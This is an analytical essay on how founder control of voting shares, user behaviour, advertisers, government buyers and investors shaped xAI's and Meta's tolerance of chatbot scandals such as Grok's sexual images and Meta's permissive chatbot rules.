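The Council of Institutional Investors, an American association of pension funds and other large investors, objected to most of this three days before SpaceX completed its registration. In a letter to Musk and his board, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), the council asked for one vote per share or, failing that, a sunset clause that would end the unequal votes within seven years unless each class of shareholders voted to keep them. It also objected to the weak requirements for independent directors, the thresholds for proposals and lawsuits, and bylaws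 that send most shareholder disputes to a Texas business court or to arbitration and rule out class actions.

The association accepted that founder-led companies "can and do create substantial value". It defends investors' rights, and its complaint was about accountability to investors, but a shareholder worried about Grok would need the same rights as one worried about profits.

If enough unhappy investors sell, the share price falls and the founder becomes poorer. At an ordinary company, a falling price also puts the chief executive's job at risk, because directors lose patience or a hostile bidder appears. Musk and Zuckerberg risk losing wealth this way, but not their jobs.

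### How control changes the decision

In the formula from the first section, a firm holds a feature back when p × w × (D + sV) > G. Owner control affects w, the weight the decision-maker gives to the loss. It does not make a scandal less likely or customers more forgiving.

The founder's small stake in the company cannot by itself explain why w is low. An owner with 13.5% of the shares bears 13.5% of the loss from a scandal, but he also receives only 13.5% of the gain from the risky feature. If he cares only about money, he will make the same choice as an owner with 100%.

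The small stake matters once the owner gets something from the feature that he does not share with other investors, such as political influence or the pleasure of annoying his critics. Call the value of this personal benefit B, and his share of the company a. He then holds the feature back only if

a × [p × (D + sV) − G] > B

In the earlier example, the full expected loss was $0.3 billion and the gain $0.2 billion, so releasing the chatbot would cost shareholders a net $100 million. An owner with 13.5% of the shares would bear $13.5 million of that loss, and would release the chatbot if the personal benefit were worth more to him than $13.5 million. An owner with 47% would need a benefit worth more than $47 million. When the benefit exactly equals the owner's share of the loss, the effect is the same as lowering w to about 0.67, the break-even value found earlier. These sums are small for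 a billionaire, so the argument is worth taking seriously even for Musk, who has a great deal of his own money in SpaceX.

Hired chief executives have personal aims too, and many own far less than 13.5% of their companies, but a board can dismiss them for indulging those aims.

There is some evidence that personal aims mattered in Musk's case. He wanted Grok to be politically incorrect, and a former employee said he regarded safety as a kind of censorship. His rewards at SpaceX are also unusual. Semafor reports that he will receive another billion shares if the company puts a million people on Mars. Investors who buy into such a company can hardly expect its founder to put next year's profit first. But Musk also pressed his staff to increase the time people spent with Grok, which is an ordinary commercial aim, and an inexpensive way to achieve it may have seemed worth a scandal.

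The evidence suggests that Zuckerberg acted mostly for business reasons. If his reported fear of missing the next social network led him to estimate G very highly, he could have fully weighed the risk of scandal and still decided to release the companions. His control would still have mattered, because nobody could make him accept a lower estimate.

### How Meta's other shareholders voted

If Zuckerberg's control kept Meta from being more careful, its other shareholders should have wanted more care than he did. The annual meeting of 27 May 2026 offers a partial test. Investors voted there on several proposals about AI, hate and child safety, nine months after Reuters exposed the Content Risk Standards.

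Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the official vote counts but does not separate the two classes of shares. corpgov estimated how other investors voted by subtracting Zuckerberg's 3.4 billion votes from those against each proposal. This assumes that he voted all his shares and followed the board's recommendation, which is very likely but not certain.

| Proposal | Support, all votes | Estimated support without Zuckerberg |
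|---|---|---|
| Move to one vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Report on oversight of the data used for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Assess the use of chatbot conversations to personalize advertising and content | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on antisemitism and other hate on Meta's platforms | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Study tying executives' pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

Most outside investors wanted equal voting rights, but Zuckerberg's votes defeated the proposal. His votes did not change the result on the other four proposals. Nearly nine in ten of the votes that weren't his were cast against even a study of linking pay to child safety.

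An investor who cared about children's safety and disliked the chatbots could still have voted against that study, by agreeing with Meta's board that its pay committee was best placed to design executives' pay. Tying pay to child safety would also have put pressure only on Zuckerberg's subordinates, because he takes a salary of $1 and receives no bonus or new shares. Neither side emphasized this flaw. No proposal on the ballot was directly about romantic chatbots.

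Support was higher in earlier votes. By the backers' count in Meta's proxy statement, child-safety proposals won 53.8% of the votes outside management's control in 2023 and 59.1% in 2024. In those two years, Zuckerberg's shares probably defeated a demand that most other investors supported, shortly before and during the period when Meta was loosening its chatbots' limits. The proposal on antisemitism and hate received more than 46% of independent votes in 2025, by its supporters' estimate (ICCR), and less than half of that a year later. The wording of the child-safety proposals changed, so the fall from 59% to 11% is an imperfect measure of how much investors cared, but nothing in the 2026 result suggests that they were trying hard to restrain Zuckerberg.

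Meta's other investors also wanted to keep Zuckerberg. Without the votes from his own shares, he would still have won about 79% of the vote for his board seat. Some investors may have backed him because opposing him was pointless, though that did not stop 85% from supporting equal voting rights at the same meeting. Meta's revenue had grown by 22% in 2025, and a board that answered only to these investors would probably have left him in charge.

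### Google's founders also had the votes

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control about 52% of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, with a much smaller share of the stock, according to the shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. They also had voting control when Google refused to demonstrate LaMDA publicly. If owner control were enough to make a firm tolerate scandal, Google should have been among the first to release a chatbot.

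One difference is that Page and Brin no longer ran the company. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists both as board nominees, alongside Pichai, the chief executive they had put in charge. Pichai had no majority of votes to protect him, so he had the usual reasons to avoid an embarrassment. Musk and Zuckerberg both control the votes and run their companies. That combination may matter more than the votes alone, but three companies are too few to establish this, and the men also differ in temperament.

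Meta's own history is a better test because Zuckerberg ran the company throughout and his voting power barely changed. He already held a majority of the votes in 2022 and 2023, when Meta's chatbots were so cautious that they were boring, so his voting power can't explain why Meta later loosened its rules. ChatGPT's success and his own impatience with cautious products explain that better. His control did mean that once he had changed his mind, Clegg and the safety staff had nobody above him to appeal to.

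### The case for founder control

Defenders of dual-class shares say that they protect a company from investors who want quick results. Meta's board makes this argument in its proxy statement and adds that various studies have found no harm to performance. Critics tend to overlook that the argument also applies to AI safety. When a rival releases something exciting, investors may press a cautious firm to follow, and a founder with a majority of the votes can refuse. He could also pay for safety tests that would not show up in profits for years. Both might be harder for a company with dispersed owners. Control therefore protects a founder's approach to risk, whether it is careful or reckless.

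Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, go further and argue that a founder with a large holding and a majority of votes solves the problem Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described in their 1932 book. Critics often cite the book for its warning about companies in which ownership and control were separated. Sonnenfeld and Tian reply that Berle and Means feared that millions of small shareholders would be too scattered to supervise a hired manager who owns no stock. The argument has some force for Musk, who would bear nearly half of any loss, but it is weaker for Zuckerberg. It also doesn't deal with an owner who is willing to lose money to get what he wants, since a large stake makes his choices expensive for him without giving anyone else a say in them.

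Legal scholars disagree mainly about how long such control should last. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017) accept that a founder's vision may justify extra votes when a company first sells shares. They argue that the benefit tends to fade as the founder ages and the market changes, while the costs tend to grow as he sells stock. They also expect him to want to keep control after it becomes harmful, because he bears only a fraction of the damage and keeps all of the private benefits. They propose a sunset clause, which would end the extra votes on a fixed date unless other shareholders voted to extend them. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2019) argue in *The Problem of Sunsets* that any fixed date is arbitrary. They prefer to end unequal votes when a specified event occurs, such as the founder's departure.

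The choice between the two remedies would have mattered at Meta. Facebook went public in May 2012, so a seven-year sunset would have ended Zuckerberg's majority in 2019 unless the other shareholders had voted to extend it. An event-based rule would have changed nothing, because he never left. With ordinary shares, he would have had about one-seventh of the votes when his staff proposed parental controls for the chatbots, and a board that disagreed with him could have insisted on the controls. At SpaceX, even a seven-year sunset would leave Musk in control of Grok until 2033.

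## Did the scandals drive users away or bring them in?

Musk and Zuckerberg could withstand losing some users over a scandal, but there is little sign that either lost many. People downloaded Grok far more often in January 2026, at the height of the scandal over sexual images, than a month earlier. Meta AI kept growing after Reuters exposed the Content Risk Standards in August 2025. The reasons were probably different. Grok was a small product that could win new users while offending people who had never used it. Most of Meta's users had friends and family on its apps and would have lost that contact by leaving.

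### How a brand can gain by giving offence

When a company takes a side on a divisive question, some customers who disagree will leave, and some people who agree will switch from its competitors. A small brand is more likely to gain overall because it has few customers to lose and many potential customers to win. In *Should Your Brand Pick a Side?*, Hydock, Paharia and Blair (2021) assume that half the public supports the company's stance, half opposes it, and a customer who objects is twice as likely to leave as an outsider who approves is to join. Under these assumptions, a brand gains customers if its market share is below one third.

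Their reasoning also works for stances that most people dislike. Let m be the brand's market share and q the share of the public that opposes the stance. The brand gains customers if

(1 − m) × (1 − q) > 2 × m × q

The left side represents approving outsiders and the right side represents objecting customers, who are weighted double because they react twice as strongly. The condition holds when q is below (1 − m)/(1 + m).

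| Brand's market share | Opposition above which it loses customers |
|---|---|
| 3% | 94% |
| 15% | 74% |
| 33% | 50% |
| 60% | 25% |

Hydock and colleagues tested the idea in experiments. In one, participants chose between sneakers in an artificial market where the researchers had set each brand's market share. Some read that a brand had taken a stance on gun control and that insiders considered it authentic. Others read that insiders called the stance a marketing ploy, and a third group read nothing about politics. The authentic stance raised the small brand's chance of being chosen from 26% to 38%, while the supposed ploy lowered it to 18%. The large brand's chance fell from 61% to 47% with the authentic stance and to 33% with the supposed ploy. In another experiment, a small brand gained customers even though 72% of participants opposed its stance.

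*Corporate Political Positioning and Sales* (2023) points out that hardly any research links companies' political positions directly to what people buy, and that the study by Hydock and colleagues relied on laboratory experiments. Choosing a shoe in an experiment is different from spending money on one. In a 2018 survey that Hydock and colleagues cite, 83% of marketing chiefs thought it inappropriate for their firm to take a stance on politically charged issues. Rice Business treats companies that benefit from political activism as exceptions. But the researcher Hou told UVA Darden that a few companies may need customers from only one political camp.

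### Grok as the small brand

Grok looks like one of the exceptions. It had about 3% of visits to chatbot websites in the spring of 2026, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year*. Its share was higher on phones, reaching a record 15.2% of the app market early that year, Fortune (2026) reported. The model predicts that Grok, with a 15% share, would gain users from a stance that up to 74% of the public opposed.

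Musk also promised unfiltered answers, which the market leaders did not offer, and accused OpenAI of building "woke AI". Few people could have doubted that he meant it, which matters because a small brand in the sneaker experiment gained only if its stance seemed authentic. People can also try Grok for free and keep using ChatGPT, whereas participants in the experiment had to choose between brands. This should make it easier for Grok to attract new users, but also to lose them.

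This explains why xAI might tolerate anger over politically incorrect answers, but it explains the Hitler posts less well. xAI disowned them within a day and could not have expected many people to join Grok because of them. The posts' effect on usage is also hard to measure, because xAI released Grok 4 the next day and the companion chatbots a week later.

The sexual images are a different case, because someone who wants to undress a classmate in a photograph need not approve of xAI or share Musk's politics. He only needs to learn that Grok will do it, and a scandal is an effective way for him to find out. Some of the states suing xAI argue that its weak safeguards were a selling point. If they are right, the appeal was what the product could do, which is a simpler mechanism than the one Hydock and colleagues studied.

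### The surge of January 2026

Average daily downloads of the Grok app worldwide were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January 2026 than in the same days of December, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower that Siddiqui and colleagues report. Grok also entered the top ten of Apple's free app ranking and reached first place in some countries.

Musk boasted about the rankings and posted repeatedly about rising usage while criticism of the images grew. The numbers he cared about most were good, and a scandal is unlikely to make someone more cautious if he sees mainly its benefits.

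But the scandal was not the only possible cause. January was the fourth month in a row of growth for Grok's app. It had about 47 million monthly users in December and just over 60 million in January, according to estimates by the web analytics firm Similarweb that AIgazine reproduces. Competitors' traffic also rose in January. Fortune reports that visits to ChatGPT recovered after falling for two months, and preliminary figures put Gemini above 2 billion monthly visits for the first time.

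Grok had also surged a year earlier without a scandal about images, reaching the top of Apple's app store in February 2025 after xAI released Grok 3 (Fortune, 2025). Appfigures' *Grok Dethroned ChatGPT Last Week* (2025) emphasized that xAI was giving away a product that competed with a paid version of ChatGPT. In its review of 2025, Similarweb (2026) names February as Grok's strongest month and the Grok 3 launch as the main cause of its growth that year. A better model and free access can therefore produce a surge by themselves.

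Events after January suggest that the image tool did matter. Downloads fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to AppMagic, another analytics firm. Social Media Today took these figures from the Wall Street Journal. During that period, xAI limited some of Grok's functions to paying users and restricted sexual images of real people. Republic World's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead* attributes much of the January growth to the image feature.

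The timing fits, but xAI tightened the limits on content and ended some free access at almost the same time. A user who left in February may have wanted nude pictures or may have refused to pay for harmless ones. Some of the new users had probably come out of curiosity and would have left anyway. Most likely, the scandal and the image tool together added a good deal to growth that was already under way, but monthly totals can't show how much each contributed.

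### Users who stayed and users who paid

Grok gained users despite the fall in downloads, according to SpaceX. Downloads count only new installations, so an app can gain users while its downloads fall. The company reported that 117 million people used Grok's AI features in the month to 31 March 2026, up from 89 million in the month to 31 December, a 31% increase over the quarter in which the scandal peaked.

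The figure is broad, however, because it includes anyone with an X or Grok account who used a Grok feature at least once in 30 days, in the Grok app or on X. A person who asked Grok to explain one joke on X counts as much as one who talks to it every day. The figure can therefore rise even while downloads of the separate app fall sharply.

X and Grok's combined monthly users grew from 520 million in December to about 550 million in March. SpaceX tries not to double-count people who use both, but calls the figure an estimate. Some users surely left in disgust, but more people joined or returned.

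Few of Grok's users paid for it. About 1.9 million people subscribed to its paid versions, according to Social Media Today, which is 1.6% of Grok's 117 million users. Another 4.4 million paid for X Premium, and some of them may have done so partly for Grok. In the second quarter of 2026, a few months after Grok had been in headlines around the world, only 0.174% of the 260,000 Americans surveyed by the research firm Recon Analytics paid for it, according to Republic World.

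The scandal brought xAI a lot of attention but no obvious surge in paying customers. This helps explain why the threat of losing users did not worry the company much. Grok had so few paying users that little subscription income was at risk, and Musk cared about how many people used Grok and how long they spent with it.

### How much of Grok's use was sexual?

In June 2026, Grace Kay and Theo Wayt of The Information reported that two recent xAI employees estimated that sexual material, including pornographic images, videos and adult role-play, made up well over half of Grok's traffic (quoted in Gruber, 2026). Herald Business reported that even Grok's coding model received many requests for pornography, apparently because it was cheaper to use.

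The estimate comes from two people, and xAI has not published a figure to check it against. It also measures traffic, most of which could come from a minority of heavy users. According to SpaceX's prospectus, xAI's models produced 10 billion images and 2 billion videos a month in early 2026. That is about 85 images for every monthly user of Grok's features, although other companies' software may have requested some of them. Most people do not make that many, so a fairly small group probably made a very large share. Herald Business notes that the prospectus did not mention how much of the output was sexual.

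The estimate that over half of Grok's traffic was sexual includes conversations with Ani and pictures of invented adults. Only about 3% of the public conversations that Fontana and colleagues studied included a sexualized image of a real person. The share may be higher in private use, but the gap is so wide that most sexual use of Grok probably did not involve real people who had not consented.

If the employees were right, xAI had found a large market that its biggest competitors mostly avoided, which gave it a strong commercial reason to keep spicy mode despite public disapproval. It had much less reason to let strangers undress women in photographs, because it could have met most of the demand without that. The worst images are therefore more likely to have come from neglect than from intent.

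The strategy hurt xAI's relationship with its skilled engineers, who are harder to replace than users of a free app. Herald Business reports that pornography Grok made from real people's photographs disturbed engineers, and that some left after xAI assigned them to work on Ani instead of technical projects.

### Did the gain last?

Grok's web traffic showed no lasting jump after the headlines of January 2026. In the middle of that month Grok passed the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in web traffic for the first time, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s AI traffic lead narrows as Gemini gains share*. By spring it was behind again, with about 3% of visits to DeepSeek's 4%. Grok's share was about the same as a year earlier, while visits to all AI websites had risen 70% to 9.5 billion a month, as The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* reports. Grok's web traffic had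 therefore grown roughly in line with the market.

In the United States, Grok's daily users did not rise again from March until August, nor did its monthly downloads from February until August. Then xAI released Grok 4.6, a model for longer tasks. Downloads that month rose by 16.6% to 1.9 million and daily users by 1.9%, according to Apptopia, which credits the new model. But the heaviest users spent less time with Grok for the third month in a row, a bad sign for a company whose owner had championed "user active seconds".

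In December, International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) described Grok as having "stalled after a strong start". In November, EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026) still used the March figure. Use of X itself, however, revived from about July, according to Sensor Tower data cited by Sternstein (2026) in *Charts of the Week*. Sternstein was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in Musk's companies, but the data are not the firm's own.

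Grok's usage was rising in January, when people who objected to the images had the strongest reason to leave, so disgust is a poor explanation for its later stagnation. Causing offence had helped Grok get noticed, but its growth faded later, as xAI restricted the tool and competitors released better products. Over the same year, Claude's share of chatbot web visits rose from under 2% to 11.7%, International Business Times reports.

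### Why Meta's users stayed

Meta can't benefit from offence as Grok can. Billions of people, a large part of the world's population, already use its apps, so it has many more users to lose than to gain. Under the assumptions of Hydock and colleagues, a brand with 60% of its market would lose customers if more than a quarter of the public opposed its stance, and hardly anyone would defend romantic conversations between chatbots and children.

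Meta was not taking a public stance, either. Its rules were secret, so nobody could have joined Facebook because of them.

Meta AI's usage grew through the scandal. Zuckerberg told shareholders in May 2025 that the assistant had a billion monthly users, and in October he said it had more than a billion. Visits to its website rose 169% during 2025 and grew most strongly in October, two months after the Reuters article. Similarweb attributes this to Meta's social apps, advertising and wearable devices. The number of Americans using the Meta AI app each month grew 435% between June 2025 and May 2026, compared with 349% for Claude and 117% for Grok, according to Similarweb figures in Salience.

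The app's growth looks spectacular partly because Meta launched it only in April 2025, so it started from a small base. The billion users are weak evidence of approval, because Meta built the assistant into apps that people were already using. Meta AI might also have grown faster without the scandal. But if many users had left because of it, these figures should show at least a pause.

None of the usage figures separates the AI characters, the main subject of the scandal, from the general assistant. The 10 million interactions with one Meta employee's creations suggest real demand for flirtatious chatbots, but they can't show whether people used the chatbots less after August.

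Trust in Meta was also low before the chatbot scandal. In a 2021 poll by the Washington Post and George Mason University's Schar School, 72% of American internet users trusted Facebook not much or not at all to handle their personal data responsibly. The poll was about privacy and came nearly four years before the Reuters article, so it can't measure the effect of the chatbots, but it shows that distrust and heavy use can go together. Meta counted 3.48 billion daily users of its apps in June 2025 and 3.58 billion that December.

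People stay with a company they distrust when leaving would be worse for them than staying. A parent who deletes WhatsApp over the chatbots also loses the school's group chat and the messages from relatives abroad. If everyone in those groups moved to another app together, nobody would lose much, but a parent who leaves alone bears the whole loss and does almost nothing to hurt Meta. So he may tell a pollster he is angry and still keep using the app.

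The sneaker experiments leave out users' ties to their contacts, because a shopper can change brands without asking his friends to do the same. Those ties explain Meta's tolerance of risk better than positioning does. Meta could expect to keep its users through a scandal even if none of them liked what it had done. The explanation has limits, though, because the ties protect Meta's social networks more than its chatbots. Nobody needs a romantic chatbot to stay in touch with his family, and a parent can stop a child from talking to one without leaving WhatsApp.

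They also protect X, where people have spent years building up followers. xAI could therefore use Grok's rude replies to stand out among chatbots, while most people who disliked the result would still stay on X to read the news or talk to one another. Advertisers can leave more easily because they can move their spending to another network without losing social connections.

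## Did advertisers, government buyers and investors punish the firms?

Most users of Grok and Meta AI pay nothing, so the firms get their money mainly from advertisers, investors and, in xAI's case, government and business customers. One government agency withdrew from a deal with xAI after the Hitler posts, and X's advertising revenue fell in the months after the sexual images. Neither loss hurt xAI's owner much, and some large deals went ahead while the scandals were still in the news. Earlier research on corporate misconduct would have predicted roughly this outcome.

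### When misconduct costs a firm its reputation

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examines how British firms' share prices moved when a regulator announced that it had punished them. During the study period, the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange usually said nothing about a case until they had finished it, then published the offence and the penalty together. Private lawsuits rarely followed. Investors therefore learned almost everything on one day, whereas news of an American case can come out over several years.

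The study began with 341 cases from January 2001 to January 2011, of which 83 involved listed companies or their subsidiaries. The researchers narrowed these 83 to 40, dropping 28 because the news had come out early and 15 because the compensation was unknown, the firm had changed owners or other news could have moved the shares.

They used about a year of earlier prices to estimate how each firm's shares usually moved with the market, then calculated the abnormal return, the difference between the actual price change and the change expected from the market's move. If a share usually moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, and it falls 4% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is about −2.8%.

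The firms' shares fell by an average of 1.68% more than expected between the day before the announcement and the day after. The researchers estimated that the loss of reputation was nearly nine times as large as the fines. The loss depended heavily on whom the firm had harmed. In 26 cases the firm had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable financial products, and its shares fell by 2.62% on average. In the other 14 it had harmed people who did not trade with it, for example by failing to guard against money laundering. Those firms' shares rose by 0.24% on average, which could easily be due to chance.

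The study has only fourteen cases, and judging by its own statistics, the true average effect of harming outsiders could be anything from a fall of about 2% to a rise of slightly more than 2%. But American research points the same way. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost only about as much market value as they lost in legal penalties. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the study with the original data and newer cases, and again found no significant loss of reputation. By contrast, *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) estimated that companies that deceived their own investors with false accounts suffered a loss of reputation more than 7.5 times the legal penalty.

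The likely reason is self-interest. Customers who learn that a bank has cheated its customers expect to be cheated too, so they leave or demand better terms, whereas customers of a factory that has polluted a river can still buy the same product at the same price. In a VoxEU column, Armour and his co-authors concluded that regulators should impose much greater penalties for harm to outsiders, since the market does so little to punish it.

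They also found that larger firms lost proportionally less. All this research concerns official penalties, and most of the British firms were financial companies, so it is only a rough guide to a scandal that journalists expose at an AI company.

### Who was harmed, and who was paying?

The women and children in Grok's sexual images were mostly outsiders in this sense. Some had X accounts, but few can have been important paying customers of xAI. The Hitler posts offended Jews and many other people, whether or not they had ever used Grok.

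Meta's case is less clear, because the children and Thongbue Wongbandue were using its products. They did not pay Meta, which sells its users' attention to advertisers. Meta would have lost revenue if many such users had left, but few seem to have done so, and advertisers were still getting the audience they had paid for.

Advertisers have one selfish reason to care about harm to other people: they don't want their brand to appear beside something disgusting. This applies more to X, where Grok posted in public, than to private conversations with Meta's chatbots.

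### X's advertisers

Advertisers had punished Musk before. In November 2023, IBM, Apple, Disney and other large companies stopped advertising on X after he endorsed an antisemitic post and the watchdog group Media Matters reported that ads were appearing beside pro-Nazi material. Musk told them, with an obscenity, that he did not want their money. X sued Media Matters. In August 2024 it also sued an advertisers' trade group and several of its members over what it called an illegal boycott. The trade group shut down its brand-safety programme within days.

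SpaceX counts X as part of its AI business, whose revenue fell by $341 million in 2024 because of lower advertising sales. But Musk attacked the advertisers who left, which suggests that he gave little weight to such losses or thought he could frighten the advertisers into coming back.

In 2025, the year of Grok's Hitler posts, the AI business's revenue rose 22% to $3.2 billion. Advertising contributed $116 million of the increase, subscriptions to X and Grok $365 million and data licensing $88 million. Advertising revenue may have dipped in July and August without showing in the annual total. But SpaceX says that advertisers typically have short contracts that they can cancel, so those who wanted to leave after the posts could have done so quickly. If many did, spending by other advertisers more than made up for the loss over the year.

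Advertisers may have tolerated the posts because they had already taken Musk's behaviour into account, or because X's ad prices were attractive. They may also have feared being sued. American regulators had taken up a complaint much like Musk's in June 2025, when they let the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic merge on condition that the new company not join boycotts based on publishers' politics. Such pressure makes a boycott harder to organize, so advertisers may stay with a company even if they think badly of it.

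The picture changed in 2026.

| Period | Change in X's advertising revenue from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| 2025 | +$116 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | −$100 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | −$83 million |

The first quarter began at the height of the scandal over sexual images. SpaceX blamed the fall on an overhaul of its advertising platform, which it said had briefly affected sales. MediaPost's *SpaceX Earnings Reveal X's Incredible Shrinking Ad Biz* (2026) put X's advertising revenue for the second quarter at $367 million, up from the previous quarter but about 18% lower than a year earlier.

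A company trying to sell shares has a motive to blame lost sales on a technical change rather than on disgusted customers. But it could get into legal trouble for inventing a technical explanation, so the overhaul probably did reduce sales. The large decline in the second quarter is harder to attribute to a brief interruption. Some advertisers may have left because of the images, and others may have found the rebuilt system worse. SpaceX has not published the monthly figures or the names of departing advertisers that could settle the question.

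If the images caused the whole decline, they cost X $183 million in half a year, a large sum for a social network of its size. But in the first quarter alone, subscriptions to X and Grok brought in $177 million more than a year earlier. The AI business as a whole still grew by 12.5% that quarter.

X's advertising was also becoming a small part of its owner's revenue. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* calculates that the AI business without X's advertising made up 6.7% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025. The whole AI business made up about 17%, so advertising must have been about 10%. By the second quarter of 2026, it was less than 5%.

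Much of the damage to X's advertising business also predated the image scandal. Techdirt's *SpaceX’s Earnings Show Elon Wiped Out Two-Thirds Of Twitter’s Ad Business* (2026) blames Musk for the loss of two-thirds of that business since his takeover. Bell (2026), in *We just got our first real look*, also writes that advertisers seemed to spend far less on X than they once had. Many of the advertisers most likely to object to Grok had probably already left, so there were fewer who might leave over the images.

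### Meta's advertisers

Meta's advertisers hardly reacted. The company's advertising revenue was $46.6 billion in the second quarter of 2025, before Reuters exposed the Content Risk Standards, $50.1 billion in the third quarter, when the article appeared, and $58.1 billion in the fourth. Year-over-year growth in those quarters was 21%, 26% and 24%. A boycott large enough to matter would have slowed that growth.

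Meta had survived an organized boycott before. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook over hate speech, yet its total revenue that quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier. Many of its millions of advertisers are small businesses that depend on its apps to find customers. Leaving in protest is harder for them than for a famous brand because they may lose much of their trade. When some advertisers do leave, others can buy their ad space.

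A few brands may have spent less with Meta because of the chatbots, but losses that small wouldn't be visible in its rising revenue. An executive looking at these results would have had little reason to think that advertisers cared what a chatbot said to a child.

### How Grok lost and regained the American government

The clearest case of a customer pulling back was the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the rest of the federal government. Its staff met xAI representatives on 4 June 2025, according to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*. By late June the agency had added Grok to its main list of approved products through the reseller Carahsoft. A larger deal, like those it was negotiating with other AI companies, was close.

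The agency's leaders did not immediately back away from Grok after the Hitler posts. An employee told Wired that they were still asking about progress on Grok the following week, and that staff responded by asking whether their bosses read the newspapers, according to Landymore's *White House Orders Government Workers to Deploy Elon Musk’s “MechaHitler” AI*.

The Defense Department was less troubled. On 14 July, six days after the posts, it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It had presumably chosen the companies before the scandal, but it could still have postponed the announcement about xAI.

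In early August the GSA announced deals with Anthropic and OpenAI but not with xAI. It also left Grok out of USAi, its new AI platform for federal workers, and Grok disappeared from Carahsoft's federal offerings. Two of Wired's sources believed that Grok's antisemitic posts had ended xAI's deal.

The agency did not confirm that. It told FedScoop that the absence of a model "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination". Zach Whitman, its chief AI officer, said his staff still had to evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 together before taking the results to a safety board. Musk had also fallen out with President Trump that summer, which could have slowed a deal by itself. Still, the agency had listed Grok and then removed it, so a routine delay in testing does not fully explain what happened.

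xAI was off the list for only a few weeks. In late August Josh Gruenbaum, who ran the GSA's purchasing arm, wrote to staff that Grok "needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH", meaning the White House. By that Friday, Grok 3 and Grok 4 were on the agency's online marketplace. Public Citizen and other advocacy groups asked the White House budget office to keep agencies from using Grok, without success.

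In September the GSA announced that any federal agency could use Grok for 42 cents. The offer runs for 18 months, until March 2027, and the GSA called it the longest and cheapest of its AI agreements so far. xAI also promised to provide engineers to help agencies set up the software. Gruenbaum, who had sent the email, publicly thanked the company.

If 100 agencies accepted the offer, xAI would earn $42, so the deal that the scandal delayed brought in almost no direct revenue. xAI wanted the deal because agencies might use it to upgrade to more expensive subscriptions that meet stricter security standards, and because it lets xAI tell other customers that the American government uses Grok.

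The GSA's staff seem to have reacted to the Hitler posts much as customers would be expected to under the reputational argument, but the White House then overruled them. A politically connected supplier can appeal to officials above the people who would have to use its product. A company without those connections might have stayed off the list for years.

The Pentagon continued to adopt Grok despite the scandal over its sexual images. On 12 January 2026, while the scandal was still in the news, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would join the AI tools on the Pentagon's networks. In February, as advocacy groups were again asking the government to stop using Grok, xAI agreed to let the military use it in classified systems. The department was then in a dispute with Anthropic, which would not let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.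 A buyer that objects to such limits may prefer a supplier with few restrictions to one with a good reputation.

The government did not noticeably punish SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, either. SpaceX won two large Space Force contracts for satellite networks in the second quarter of 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Starlink's revenue from government customers fell by $175 million in the first quarter, but no evidence links the decline to Grok. SpaceX gives no reason for it, and income from such contracts depends on how much work the company completes in each period.

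Ordinary Starlink customers did not seem to mind either. The service had 10.3 million subscribers in March 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, though lower prices and expansion abroad account for much of the growth. Any spillover from Grok to satellite internet was too weak to see, as the earlier research on toys and cars would suggest for such different products.

### What investors paid for xAI

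xAI announced on 6 January 2026 that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than it had sought. Grok was producing sexual images by the hundred thousand that week. The investors included Fidelity, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and the chip maker Nvidia. Tesla, Musk's own car company, agreed ten days later to put in another $2 billion.

Investors negotiate a round of this size for weeks or months, so most of them had probably agreed on a price before the images became notorious. The announcement therefore shows only that the scandal did not make them withdraw. Some also had other reasons to stay; Nvidia, for example, was selling xAI its chips.

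On 2 February SpaceX acquired xAI in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). That figure is weak evidence of Grok's reputation among outsiders, because Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller. A higher price for xAI would have shifted value from SpaceX's other shareholders to xAI's.

The share sale in June 2026 was a better test, because outside investors could refuse to buy. The prospectus passage that warned them of a backlash over spicy mode also covered Grok's "Unhinged" voice mode. SpaceX wrote that such modes carried "heightened risks", including misinformation, harassment and "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". It added that the modes could lead to lawsuits or cause business partners to limit sales of its products. Elsewhere it said that Apple or Google could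 remove its apps for breaking app store rules.

Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves if investors later sue, so the warning in SpaceX's prospectus does not show how likely the company thought another scandal was. It mentions users, advertisers and distribution partners, but does not specifically mention losing rocket or Starlink customers.

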